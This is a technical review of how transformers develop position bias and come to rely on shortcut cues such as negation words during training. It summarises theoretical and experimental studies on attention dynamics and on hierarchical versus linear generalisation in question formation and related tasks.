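The first token has more than five times the influence of the last, even though every token divided its attention equally. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that as layers are added, the first token's share of influence approaches 1 and every other token's share shrinks exponentially, whatever the words are. This happens because no allowed connection has a weight of exactly zero, so every path back to the first token carries some influence.

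Positional encodings can work against this. One scheme lowers a token's score by a fixed amount *m* for each position of distance, which favours nearby tokens in every layer. Wu and colleagues find that the combined influence over *t* layers peaks at a distance of about $t/(e^m-1)$, or about 18 tokens back with 12 layers and *m* = 0.5. More layers move the peak towards the start of the text, and a stronger distance penalty moves it towards the end.

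They also trained small attention-only networks to find a matching item among eight, with the match equally likely to be in any position. Deeper networks favoured early positions more, as the theorem predicts. Large language models are known to do worse on items in the middle, but the small networks showed this pattern only when the training data favoured both the first and last positions, so data also contributes to position bias.

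Real models do not put nearly all their weight on the first token, partly because of residual connections. These add each layer's output to the token's existing vector, so a token keeps much of its own information. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) includes them by mixing a token's own vector with the result of attention. If each counts for half in the three-token example, the shares become 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44, so the last token has the most influence and the middle one the least. Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated the mixture separately for each layer. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, their predictions were about 85% closer to the measured influence of tokens than those of the attention-only theory.

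Position bias applies equally to every word, so it does not explain why a model would use "not" as a cue rather than any other word. It could affect how much a particular "not" counts, for instance in the middle of a long prompt. It cannot explain the shortcuts that BERT learned from NLI data and the argument dataset, because BERT has no causal mask.

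## How attention comes to settle on cue words during training

The causal mask favours some positions from the start, but an attention head starts to give particular words more weight only as training changes its scores. The first changes are simple enough to work out by hand, and they favour a word that predicts the label by itself over a pair of words that predict it only together.

### The push on an attention score

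An attention head outputs $h=\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, where the weights $\alpha_j$ are computed from scores $s_j$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$, moving $h$ in the direction $-g$ makes the correct label more likely.

The weights sum to 1, so raising one token's score raises its weight and lowers all the others:

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_k}{\partial s_j}=\alpha_k\,(\delta_{kj}-\alpha_j)$$

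Here $\delta_{kj}$ is 1 if $k$ and $j$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. Adding up the effects on $h$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}=\sum_k (g\cdot v_k)\,\alpha_k\,(\delta_{kj}-\alpha_j)=\alpha_j\; g\cdot(v_j-h)$$

Gradient descent moves each score against its gradient, so a token's score rises if its value vector points towards the correct label more than the current average does. The rise is proportional to the attention weight the token already has.

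Suppose the hypothesis is "Nobody is swimming today", the correct label is "contradiction", and the head gives each of the four words a weight of 0.25. Suppose the value of "nobody" already points towards "contradiction", so that $-g\cdot v$ is 1 for "nobody" and 0 for the other three words. The weighted average of $-g\cdot v$ is 0.25. The push on the score of "nobody" is therefore 0.25 × (1 − 0.25), or 0.1875, and the push on each of the others is 0.25 × (0 − 0.25), or −0.0625.

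At first, the push toward a cue word gets stronger as its attention weight rises. If $g$ stays the same, a cue with weight $\alpha$ gets a push of $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which grows from 0.1875 at a weight of 0.25 to 0.25 at a weight of 0.5, then shrinks to 0.09 at a weight of 0.9. The gradient $g$ also shrinks as the model becomes more confident of the correct label.

The training data determine how consistent the push on the score is. In SNLI, 84% of the examples containing "no" were contradictions. In the other 16%, a value that points towards "contradiction" makes the prediction worse, so the push reverses. If every push has a size of 0.1875, the average is (0.84 − 0.16) × 0.1875, or about 0.13. A word that appears equally often with and without the label would get no push on average.

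### Why a pair of words gets no push at the start

In the example, "nobody" already had a helpful value. At the start of training, no value points reliably towards any label, so the values have to change before the formula can push attention towards useful words. The gradient for a token's value is $\alpha_j g$, so with equal weights, the value of every word in a text moves towards that text's label by the same amount. Over the whole training set, these moves add up for "nobody" and cancel for a word that occurs equally often with every label. This amounts to counting which words go with which labels, which a classifier without attention can also do.

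Now suppose that a set of film reviews contains equal numbers of four phrases:

| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| so good | Positive |
| so bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each of the four words occurs equally often with both labels, so the training updates to its value cancel out. No word's value comes to favour either label, and training does not consistently raise or lower the attention scores. The pair "not" and "bad" predicts the label perfectly, but neither word alone does.

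A single attention layer with a linear output cannot represent this rule. Replacing "bad" with "good" would have to raise the prediction after "so" and lower it after "not", but in such a layer the replacement favours the same label in both cases. Adding a feed-forward network after the attention layer lets the model represent the rule, because the effect of "not" can then depend on the word beside it. The model still has to learn that dependence from small random weights, while training consistently strengthens its response to a single cue from the first steps.

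Real reviews are less balanced. If "not" is more common in negative reviews, its value vector starts to point towards "negative" before the model has learned anything about how "not" changes the meaning of "bad".

### Word associations before attention

Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, found this order in recurrent networks that use attention to translate or classify text. They trained each network normally, then trained another copy with all attention weights fixed at the same value. In the second copy, they measured how strongly each word, taken alone, supported the correct output. They then checked whether the word with the most attention in the normal network was among the top 5% of words by this measure:

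| Task | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup topics | 65% | 5% |
| IMDB film reviews | 53% | 5% |
| AG News topics | 39% | 6% |
| Multi30k translation | 31% | 7% |
| Short film-review sentences | 20% | 8% |

The network with fixed attention evidently learned many of the associations that determine where attention goes in normal training. On IMDB, its associations largely matched those of an even simpler model that averages word vectors.

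Snell and colleagues also trained a network to copy its input when single words carried no information. Every input contained the same 40 words in a different order, so each input word occurred equally often with every output word. The network failed to learn to copy in some of the 20 runs. When they drew the 40 words from a vocabulary of 60, so that the words varied from one input to the next, it learned every time. Copying was just as easy to represent in both cases, so the failures came from training.

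Models with eight attention heads were much more likely to succeed on the hard version. One head was enough to represent the solution, but eight random starting points made it more likely that at least one would lead to it.

These networks are not transformers, and Snell and colleagues call their account an approximation. The account assumes that information about a word stays at that word's position. But in a toy task where the label depended on a single keyword, long training with fixed attention moved the strongest signal from the keyword to the end of the sequence, because the recurrent part of the network had carried it there.

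Yang, Wang and colleagues derived a similar order for a transformer in *Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* (2024). Their model has one attention layer followed by a linear output network, and all its attention matrices train together from random starting weights. The task is to detect whether two target words both occur in a text. They assume that word embeddings are at right angles to each other, that one common word appears in every text, and that each irrelevant word appears only once in the training set.

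They proved that training has two phases. In the first, the output network learns to classify every training example correctly while the attention scores barely change. In the second, attention and the output network change together. Each target word's attention shifts toward the other target word and away from the common word, which makes the correct predictions more confident.

Each target word is a useful cue here, unlike "not" and "bad" in the balanced reviews, because three-quarters of the texts that contain one target word also contain the other. The output network therefore first learns to treat either word as a sign of the positive label. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, the loss on texts with only one target word rose before it fell. The output network corrected the error by giving the common word a negative effect. For example, if the target words count +2 each and the common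 word −3, a text with both targets scores +1 and a text with one scores −1. The model thus began to rely on a single-word shortcut and then stopped using it before attention had changed much.

Han and Ghoshdastidar study the single-word cue in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (October 2026). They trained a transformer with one attention head and a linear output to decide whether a string contains a particular symbol. The strings can be any length, and half contain the symbol. The model has no positional encodings because the order of the symbols does not matter. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, the average string is 49 symbols long.

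They compared several orders of training:

| Order of training | Accuracy on new strings |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 50% |
| Output layer only | 86% |
| One attention step, then the output layer | 76% |
| One output step, one attention step, then the output layer | 100% |
| Both together | 100% |

They also proved that the attention-first order fails for at least one target symbol, no matter how large the attention step is or what fixed weights the output layer starts with. This is because, as the derivation showed, the attention scores get no information about which symbol matters until the output layer responds differently to the target symbol.

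The 86% shows that most of the benefit of a single-word cue was available without training attention. Learned attention supplied the rest, probably because it stops the other symbols in a long string from diluting the cue.

The order is less strict with several heads. On a task that required two symbols to be present, a model with four heads, far fewer than large transformers have, reached 94% when only its attention was trained and 99% when everything was trained together. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that with four random sets of output weights, some head may favour a target symbol from the start.

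### Distinctive words and frequent words

*Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines which words attention settles on when several are associated with an output. It analyses a one-layer transformer that predicts the next token, assuming that the model has no positional encoding, that the input is very long, and that the output layer learns much faster than attention. Han and Ghoshdastidar's result suggests that, even without this last assumption, training may need the output layer to learn before attention does.

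Tian and colleagues call a token distinct if it occurs with only one possible next token, and common if it occurs with several. They proved that the attention scores of distinct tokens rise during training and that, if there is a single common token, its score falls. Among distinct tokens, those that occur most often with the current token gain weight fastest. This growth slows sharply after a time that depends on the learning rates, and the weights then barely change, with attention still spread over several tokens.

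If we treat labels as next tokens, "nobody" in SNLI is a distinct token because it occurred only in contradictions, but "no" is a common token because it sometimes occurred with other labels. The theorem separates perfect cues like "nobody" from all other words, and it needs further conditions when there are several common tokens. Most shortcuts in text depend on imperfect cues like "no", and the average push in the gradient formula is a better guide for these.

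Tian and colleagues conclude that a word may look distinct in a small dataset only because its counterexamples are missing, and that more data would show it to be common. This fits the shortcut literature well. For example, Niven and Kao's argument dataset was small enough that many of its words looked more predictive than they were.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, found that attention can first turn to frequent words. They studied a one-layer transformer with very small starting weights, trained on artificial sequences with one frequent token and several rare ones. They divide its training into four stages:

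1. The embeddings and output weights line up along a single direction set by token frequencies, while attention hardly changes.
2. Attention grows quickly and concentrates on the frequent token.
3. The embeddings of frequent and rare tokens move apart, and this weakens the concentration.
4. Small differences in frequency among the rare tokens open a new direction in the embeddings, and the cycle starts again.

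Similar cycles appeared in one-layer models trained on Wikipedia text and on simple children's stories. In the Wikipedia model, the token "continue" attended mostly to whitespace for part of training before settling on itself.

This seems to conflict with *Scan and Snap*, where the common token loses weight. The difference probably comes from the starting conditions. *Scan and Snap* assumes an output layer that quickly learns to tell the possible next tokens apart. In *Focus and Dilution*, the model has at first learned only how frequent each token is, so attention can rely only on frequency. A head that gives a frequent word a lot of weight early in training may therefore not be using it as a cue for anything specific.

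Different heads can also attend to the same positions at first. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained a one-layer model with three heads to predict tokens from 12 earlier positions, divided into three groups of four that influenced the next token by different amounts. After 60 steps, all three heads concentrated on the most influential group. One head had moved to the second group by step 300, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group.

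With less training data, the model completed fewer of these stages before its performance on new data stopped improving. When the three groups were equally influential, it learned one group and then the other two together, so much of the order in which it learned the groups came from the data. These heads weighted positions rather than words, but the same process could lead a model fine-tuned on a small dataset to stop after learning the strongest cue.

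### Associations in the feed-forward layers

The one-layer models above have at most a linear output network after attention. Real transformers also have non-linear feed-forward layers, which can store word associations themselves. In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) studied what attention and feed-forward layers each learn during training.

One example is the incomplete sentence "John gave a book to". The word "the" is a likely continuation because it often follows "to", whatever the rest of the text. If the text has already mentioned Mary, "Mary" may be a better continuation, but the model can find it only by attending to the earlier words.

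Their artificial task contains both kinds of prediction. A trigger token appears several times in each sequence. Half the time, the next token is a target that stays the same within a sequence but differs between sequences. The rest of the time, it is a generic token that is the same in all sequences. To predict the target, a model has to find an earlier trigger and copy what followed it.

A two-layer transformer learned to predict the generic token within a few steps and the target later. Its second attention layer attended to earlier targets and not to the generic token. When Chen, Bruna and Bietti removed the second feed-forward layer after training, the model gave the target a probability of about 98%, even though the generic token appeared half the time in the training data. That feed-forward layer evidently stored the association between the trigger and the generic token.

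A theorem about a simplified one-layer model explains the feed-forward layer's head start. After one training step from zero, the feed-forward layer favours the generic token by an amount proportional to how often that token follows the trigger. Attention favours it by about 1/*N* as much at the same learning rate, where *N* is the vocabulary size. The feed-forward layer receives the trigger directly, while untrained attention averages over the whole sequence. The attention scores themselves get no gradient in this step. A second theorem shows that once the feed-forward layer has learned the generic token, attention learns to give more weight to positions where a target follows a trigger.

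These results make it harder to blame attention for shortcuts based on word associations, since the feed-forward layers, which never mix tokens, learned faster. But unlike in text classification, the associations in this experiment depend only on the last token, which the feed-forward layer at that position receives without attention. In a BERT classifier, a feed-forward layer could add "probably a contradiction" to the vector of "not", but attention would still have to carry that information to the classification token. Removing either the association in the feed-forward layer or the attention that carries it could then make the shortcut disappear.

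A model can learn to use the context without learning the intended rule. In this task, attention matches the current trigger with an earlier copy of it. The overlap cue also relies on matching identical words, so even if attention specialises in handling context, the model could still learn shortcuts that compare two texts.

Attention layers can also store associations. When Chen, Bruna and Bietti trained a model without feed-forward layers, the attention layer's value matrix stored the generic token.

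They found a similar order in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion learned weights. Its developers released many checkpoints from its training. The test sentences mentioned two people and ended just before the name of the one who receives something. Between about 10 and 1,000 training steps, the model consistently predicted "the". It began to favor the correct name only after about 2,000 steps.

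Keeping only the strongest components of some feed-forward matrices weakened the generic prediction. After "Madrid is located in", the probability of "the" fell from 49.9% to 2.7% and that of "Spain" rose from 7.9% to 30.0%. On school maths problems, the same change raised the Phi-3 model's accuracy from 56.0% to 66.1% with one worked example in the prompt, but slightly lowered it with eight.

### Pairs of tokens before larger groups

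The idea that models learn single cues first also has a counterpart in the statistics of text. Rende and colleagues count how many tokens interact in a prediction, including the predicted token. If we treat a label as a token, the rule that "not" signals "negative" is a two-token interaction, and the rule that combines "not" with "bad" is a three-token one.

A simplified transformer, in which the attention weights are learned but do not depend on the input, was trained on artificial sequences with interactions among up to four tokens. Its loss paused at the level of the best two-token approximation, then at the level of the best three-token one, before the model learned the full pattern. In a two-layer version whose weights start at zero, the second layer begins to learn at once, while the first initially gets no gradient. The second layer can represent two-token interactions by itself, so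 the model learns those first.

For real text, Rende and colleagues made approximate copies of a collection of children's stories, each of which kept only interactions up to a certain size. They then trained a four-layer BERT-style model on the original stories and tested it on the copies:

| Largest interaction in the copy | When the loss stopped improving |
|---|---|
| 3 tokens | After about 10,000 steps |
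| 9 tokens | After about 30,000 steps |
| 33 tokens | Still improving at 100,000 steps |

A two-layer GPT-style model showed the same order. The experiment on stories shows that transformers learn small interactions before large ones. It does not show that they learn "not" as a cue before they learn to combine it with "bad", because even the simplest copy of the stories contains interactions among three tokens and so includes both the single cue and the single negation. Only the experiment on artificial sequences separates those two steps.

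The order does not seem to depend on attention either. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports that diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, also learn pairwise statistics before more complex ones, and cites the same finding for image classifiers. The data may be part of the reason. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, suggests that networks may favour patterns that occur unusually often, and that simple patterns happen to be frequent.

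### From small models to pretrained ones

The evidence on training order comes mostly from small models, and only some of it includes a check on real text:

| Study | Model analysed or trained | Check on real text |
|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | Recurrent networks with attention | Translation and classification datasets |
| Tian and colleagues | One-layer transformer | Wikipedia text, with one and three layers |
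| Yang and colleagues | One-layer transformer | None |
| Han and Ghoshdastidar | One-layer transformer | None |
| *Focus and Dilution* | One-layer transformer | Wikipedia text and children's stories |
| Yüksel and colleagues | One-layer transformer | None |
| Chen, Bruna and Bietti | One- and two-layer transformers | Checkpoints of Pythia-1B |
| Rende and colleagues | Transformers with two to four layers | Wikipedia text and children's stories |

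The tests on Wikipedia text support only part of the theory in *Scan and Snap*. Attention in the lowest layer became concentrated and then stopped changing, as the theory predicts, but this does not show that it had settled on distinctive words. The Pythia results are the most relevant to large models because they come from ordinary language-model pretraining, but the early association was between neighbouring words, not between a cue word and a label.

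The gradient formula holds for any softmax attention head in a model of any size, but pretraining changes what the values contain. If pretraining has already combined "not" and "bad" in one vector, as Hahn and colleagues' explanation of RoBERTa's results would suggest, the model could learn the phrase during fine-tuning as quickly as it learns "nobody". Otherwise, the quickest gain still comes from "not" alone.

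Fine-tuning also starts with one untrained part, the small matrix that turns the classification token's vector into logits. At first, this matrix can only use information that pretraining has already brought to that token. This matrix would probably again learn before attention changes much, but none of these studies tested this in a pretrained classifier.

The theorems also assume plain gradient descent, while most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. When Tian and colleagues used Adam in a small simulation, attention settled on different sets of distinctive tokens depending on the learning rate. The training method can therefore change which cues a model prefers, even if the architecture and data stay the same.

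A model may not keep the cue it learns first. In Yang and colleagues' task, a third of the negative texts contained the first target word but not the second, and another third contained the second but not the first, so training soon corrected the early shortcut. In the MultiNLI training set described earlier, only 0.7% of examples were entailments with one of the listed negation words. Once a model has learned the cue, its loss on most examples with those words is already low, so nearly all the training signal for learning something better has to come from these entailments.

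## Different architectures trained on the same data

A model may first learn one cue but end up following a different rule. To find out whether architecture affects the final rule, researchers train different networks on the same examples, which two rules fit equally well. They then test the networks on new examples where the rules lead to different answers. If networks that differ only in architecture give different answers, the architecture must be the reason.

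### Two rules for forming a question

The most studied case is English question formation. To turn "The zebra does chuckle" into a question, a speaker moves the auxiliary verb "does" to the front. A model could do this with a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, or with a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules work here. They disagree about "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", because the relative clause after the subject has an auxiliary of its own:

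| Rule | Auxiliary it moves | Resulting question |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | "don't", the first one | Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle? |
| Hierarchical | "do", in the main clause | Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle? |

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, used this disagreement to compare recurrent networks. During training, the networks had to turn sentences into questions, but these sentences had either no relative clause or one after the object, so the first auxiliary was always the main one. The networks also saw sentences with a relative clause after the subject, but only had to copy them. In the test, they had to turn such sentences into questions.

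Most networks made unrelated errors later in the sentence, so the researchers scored only the first word. For most networks, this word was one of the two auxiliaries over 98% of the time. A low score therefore means that a network followed the linear rule, not that it made an unrelated error.

The linear rule is a shortcut because it works for every question in the training data but fails when a relative clause follows the subject. Unlike the "not" cue and the overlap cue, it depends on word order, so results about it may not apply to those cues. It is closer to the subsequence heuristic in HANS, which also depends on word order.

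### Recurrent networks with and without attention

McCoy and colleagues trained networks with an encoder, which reads the sentence word by word, and a decoder, which writes the output. They tested three types of recurrent unit, the simple recurrent network (SRN), the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the LSTM, each with no attention, location-based attention and content-based attention. Without attention, the decoder receives only the encoder's final summary of the sentence. With attention, it can use the encoder's vector for every input word. Location-based attention computes the weights on these vectors from the decoder's state alone, while content-based attention also uses the vectors themselves, much as a transformer does.

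The table gives the percentage of test questions that began with the main auxiliary, as the median of 100 runs:

| Recurrent unit | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | Failed the ordinary test | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

The effect of attention varied widely between networks. Location-based attention raised the GRU's score by 77 points but the LSTM's by only 3. The SRN scored higher with content-based attention than with location-based attention, whereas the GRU scored higher with location-based attention.

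Part of the gap between the GRU and the LSTM came from the range of values each can hold in its state, which is unrelated to attention. A GRU keeps these values between −1 and 1, but an LSTM's can grow without limit, which makes it easier for the LSTM to count words and so to track linear position. When McCoy and colleagues put the same limit on the LSTM with location-based attention, its score rose from 5% to 43%. Removing the limit from the GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%.

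A second task shows that even the GRU's 78% did not reflect a general preference for hierarchy. The networks had to change sentences such as "My zebra by the yaks swam" to the present tense. The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject ("zebra ... swims"), and the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun ("yaks swim"). Both rules gave the same verb form in the training data. Every network in the table that passed the ordinary test followed the linear rule, with scores of 4% or less.

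The only type of network that preferred the hierarchical rule in both tasks combined words along the correct parse tree in both its encoder and its decoder. It scored 99% on questions and 94% on tense, but only 5% and 7% with trees that always branched to the right. An ordinary GRU given the correct parse as brackets in the text scored only 35% on questions and 0% on tense. SPINN also had a built-in tree but still failed on the misleading overlap pairs in HANS, so this structure does not protect a model from every shortcut.

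The ordinary GRU could represent either rule. When McCoy and colleagues added examples that fit only one rule, the GRU learned whichever rule the examples supported, with 100% accuracy on questions and 91% on tense. The networks differed in which rule they tended to learn when the data fit both.

### Small transformers prefer the linear rule

Petty and Frank (2021) tested transformers with three layers and four attention heads on the question task in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*. The median transformer began 0.03% of the test questions with the main auxiliary, the lowest score of any architecture they tried. GRUs with one type of content-based attention reached a median of 32.9%. Transformers also followed the linear rule on tense, as the recurrent networks did.

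Another of their tasks was to negate the main clause of a sentence, for example by turning "The bird will sing because the cat will swim" into "The bird will not sing because the cat will swim". In the training data, the main clause came first in every sentence that the networks had to negate. The correct output for "Because the cat will swim the bird will sing" is "Because the cat will swim the bird will not sing". Networks of all types, with and without attention, nearly always put "not" in the first clause instead, which is a clear failure to handle negation scope.

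The remaining task was to work out whom "himself" refers to. In "The boy by the king sees himself", the correct answer is the boy, but the linear rule gives the king, the nearer noun. Transformers overwhelmingly picked the nearer noun, whereas the median LSTM without attention gave the correct answer 65.8% of the time. GRUs without attention also mostly picked the nearer noun, so leaving out attention was not enough to avoid the shortcut.

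Petty and Frank conclude that transformers succeed on grammar tests because of large training sets, not because their architecture has a helpful bias. Their comparison does not isolate the effect of attention, since the transformers had three layers and vectors of length 128, while the recurrent networks had one layer and vectors of length 256. Later experiments showed that the transformers' result depended heavily on how they were trained.

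### Longer training and a different objective

Petty and Frank used early stopping, the common practice of ending training once accuracy stops improving on held-out examples similar to the training data. Those examples fit both rules, so accuracy on them can't show whether a model is still shifting from one rule to the other.

In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained models for 300,000 steps, continuing long after accuracy on examples like those in the training data had levelled off. With the best number of layers, average accuracy on the test questions rose from below 40% at the usual stopping point to between 80% and 90%. On the tense task, it rose from below 50% to about 80%. Some individual runs were almost perfect. The researchers call this delayed change structural grokking. "Grokking" is a sudden or late improvement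 on new examples in a model that has already fitted its training data.

Depth also mattered. Among models with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, those in the middle of the range succeeded most often, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely or never did. Earlier studies had used transformers with one to three layers or with 12, which may help explain their poor results.

Murty and colleagues measured how concentrated the attention weights were during training. Concentration increased in all the models, including those that never learned the hierarchical rule, so it did not predict success. A better predictor was how closely a network that combines words along a tree could approximate the transformer's internal computation. Ordinary self-attention can therefore produce tree-like processing, even though its design does not require it.

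Murty and colleagues attributed the earlier failures to early stopping and unsuitable depth, but they had also changed the training objective. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) points out that the earlier studies trained models only to produce the output from the input. Murty and colleagues used language modelling, where the model predicts every token, including those of the input sentence.

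Suppose that the input takes up tokens 1 to 11 and the question takes up tokens 12 to 21. The two losses are then

$$L_{\text{LM}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{21}\log p(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}),\qquad L_{\text{output}}=-\sum_{i=12}^{21}\log p(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives on five tasks, training every model from scratch. The tasks included questions in English and German, tense, and turning active sentences into passive ones. Only language modelling consistently led to the hierarchical rule. The most informative comparison is with prefix language modelling, because it used the same kind of transformer and causal mask and left out only the loss on the input. Self-attention was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference in results.

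The loss on the input probably helps because the input sentences contain evidence about structure. To predict "does" after "My walrus who doesn't sing", a model has to connect the verb with "walrus" across the relative clause. A model that only has to copy the finished sentence can repeat "does" without making that connection.

Ahuja and colleagues offer a more general explanation based on simplicity. For a simplified version of the tense task, they wrote some grammars that generate sentences hierarchically and others that generate them in linear order. They compared how well each kind balanced simplicity against fit to the data. Transformers learned the hierarchical rule where the hierarchical grammars did better on this measure, and failed to learn it in a case where the linear grammars did better. This is a correlation across a few datasets, but it suggests that the simplest rule for a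 whole language need not be the simplest rule for one task. Moving the first auxiliary is a simpler instruction, but a model that also has to predict whole sentences may already need the structure that the hierarchical rule uses.

### The same transformer with different sentences

If a model learns about structure from its input sentences, changing them should change the rule it learns. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) tested this in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, using the same transformer design, objective and number of training steps (300,000) throughout. They kept all the question examples and changed only the sentences the model had to copy. Some had a relative clause after the subject, which linguists call a centre-embedded clause because it interrupts the main one. Others had the relative clause at the end.

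None of 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule when the copied sentences included no centre-embedded ones, but the models strongly favoured it when all the copied sentences were centre-embedded. Every model scored 100% on ordinary test questions in both cases. The copied sentences never showed how to form a question, but training the models to predict them still changed which rule they used to form questions.

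The tense task gave a similar result. When 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most runs did worse than chance on test sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here". As the share rose towards 50%, most runs succeeded on sentences with prepositional phrases and on those with relative clauses.

Qin and colleagues also found that mixed data can make the outcome depend on chance. In one mixture, 10% of the copied sentences had no centre embedding. Some runs settled near 100% on the test questions, some settled near 0%, and others kept switching between the two rules during training. These runs had the same architecture and data and differed only in random details such as their starting weights. A difference between two architectures is therefore weak evidence unless it holds over many runs.

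Pretraining can shift a model's preferences in a similar way. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built 20 classification tasks whose training examples fit both a linguistic rule and a surface rule. For example, the label might match both whether the main verb ends in "-ing" and whether the sentence contains "the". They pretrained RoBERTa models on 1 million to 1 billion words, fine-tuned them on these tasks, and compared them with the released RoBERTa model, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

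The RoBERTa models learned to represent the linguistic features after relatively little pretraining, but they needed far more before they relied on those features over surface cues. Only the released model followed the linguistic rule with some regularity. RoBERTa has the same kind of self-attention at every stage of pretraining, so attention alone cannot determine which rule it learns in fine-tuning. These results also help explain how a pretrained model can contain information about sentence structure and still follow a surface cue after fine-tuning.

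### Matching and copying instead of inferring an order

The shortcuts in the question and tense tasks all depend on position. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found one that depends on matching tokens, which attention does easily. The study tested transitive inference, which means working out from "A ranks above B" and "B ranks above C" that A ranks above C. It used small transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. The models had to rank seven images, A to G, and learned only from neighbouring pairs, such as A and B or B and C.

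They trained the models in two ways:

- In in-weights training, the ranking stayed the same throughout, so a model could store it in its weights. The examples earlier in the sequence were irrelevant.
- In in-context training, every sequence had new images and a new ranking. The sequence listed all the neighbouring pairs with their labels, then repeated one of them as the question.

After in-weights training, the models ranked items that they had never seen paired, such as B and E. They were more accurate when the two items were further apart in the ranking, as people and animals are in similar experiments.

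After in-context training, the models answered questions about neighbouring pairs well but did not infer the order of other pairs. On those other pairs, they were above chance only when the pair included A or G, which doesn't require transitive inference because A and G are at the ends of the ranking. The models had learned to match and copy. In the first layer, each label's position took in information about the pair before it. In the second layer, the question attended to the label whose pair matched, and the model copied that label. For the question "B, C", the model found the earlier "B, C" and repeated its answer, but for "B, D" it had no earlier pair to match.

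Like the overlap cue, this shortcut relies on matching identical tokens, and adding feed-forward layers did not prevent it. But the same architecture produced a different result with in-weights training. The models could also rank distant pairs from context if their training questions included some. They learned to match and copy when that was enough to answer every training question.

Geerts and colleagues then changed the bias without changing the architecture. They first trained a model on linear regression problems, where it had to infer a linear relationship from the examples in each sequence. When they tested it on the ranking task, it inferred the order of distant pairs, and its attention spread over many positions instead of forming the matching pattern. A linear relationship extends to distant pairs. If the model treats each label as the difference between two ranks, fitting +1 for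 A and B and +1 for B and C gives +2 for A and C, which places A above C.

The study did not include a network without attention, so it does not show whether transformers are more prone to this shortcut than other networks. It also counts a failure to assume transitivity as an error, although the in-context training data never showed that the relation was transitive.

### Blurring attention to nearby words

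Changing the attention layer itself is a more direct way to study the role of attention. In *SesameBERT*, Su and Cheng (2019) changed BERT in two ways during fine-tuning and tested the result on HANS. They mixed each token's attention output with those of its neighbours, which they call Gaussian blurring, and replaced the final-layer output with a weighted combination of all the layers. They kept BERT's original pretraining and fine-tuned both versions on MultiNLI.

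The altered model scored almost three times as high as BERT on the misleading lexical overlap pairs. It still did poorly on the misleading subsequence and constituent pairs, and its accuracy on MultiNLI's main test set was slightly lower than BERT's (83.7% versus 84.6%). Su and Cheng argue that attention to local context makes models less likely to adopt heuristics. Swapping a sentence's subject and object keeps the same words but changes their neighbours, so blurring could plausibly help a model distinguish the two sentences.

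Blurring may not have caused the improvement. Su and Cheng tested the two changes separately on RTE, a small NLI dataset, but not on HANS. They also did not report how much the HANS scores varied between runs. In the UNMASK results, ordinary BERT's score on these pairs varied widely between runs, so a threefold difference between two runs could be chance.

The blur may also have been too weak to matter. In their formula, a neighbour at distance $d$ has a weight of

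$$g(d)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

compared with 1 for the token itself. Su and Cheng tried values of 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for $\sigma$ on their other tasks. At 0.5, an adjacent word has a weight of about 0.14, and at 0.3 only about 0.004. At the two smaller values, the blur does practically nothing. If they used similar values for HANS, most of the improvement may have come from combining the layers.

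Another approach is to build syntax into attention. The Tree Transformer changes the attention mechanism so that words form nested groups resembling grammatical phrases. It has to find these groups by itself, whereas the tree-based recurrent networks that learned hierarchical rules were given the correct parse. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. The ordered-neurons LSTM, a recurrent network also designed to favour hierarchy, failed in McCoy and colleagues' experiments, scoring 5% on both questions and tense.

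### Keeping relations and discarding content

The values $v_j$ that an attention layer passes on carry information about what the tokens are, and a classifier can use that information as a shortcut. *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* (Kerg et al., 2022) introduces CoRelNet, a network that removes the values. It computes the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ between all pairs of items and gives only those weights to the classifier.

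They tested it on image tasks in which the answer depends on relations between objects, such as whether two rows follow the same pattern. The test objects had shapes that the networks had not seen in training. All the networks they compared used the same kind of image encoder and normalisation step before the part that differed. Some of the results on one set of new shapes were:

| Task | CoRelNet | Transformer |
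|---|---|---|
| Are the two objects the same? | 94.7% | 96.3% |
| Does the top object occur in the bottom row? | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| Do the two rows follow the same pattern? | 97.7% | 50.3% |
| Do colour and shape each match? | 47.2% | 89.1% |

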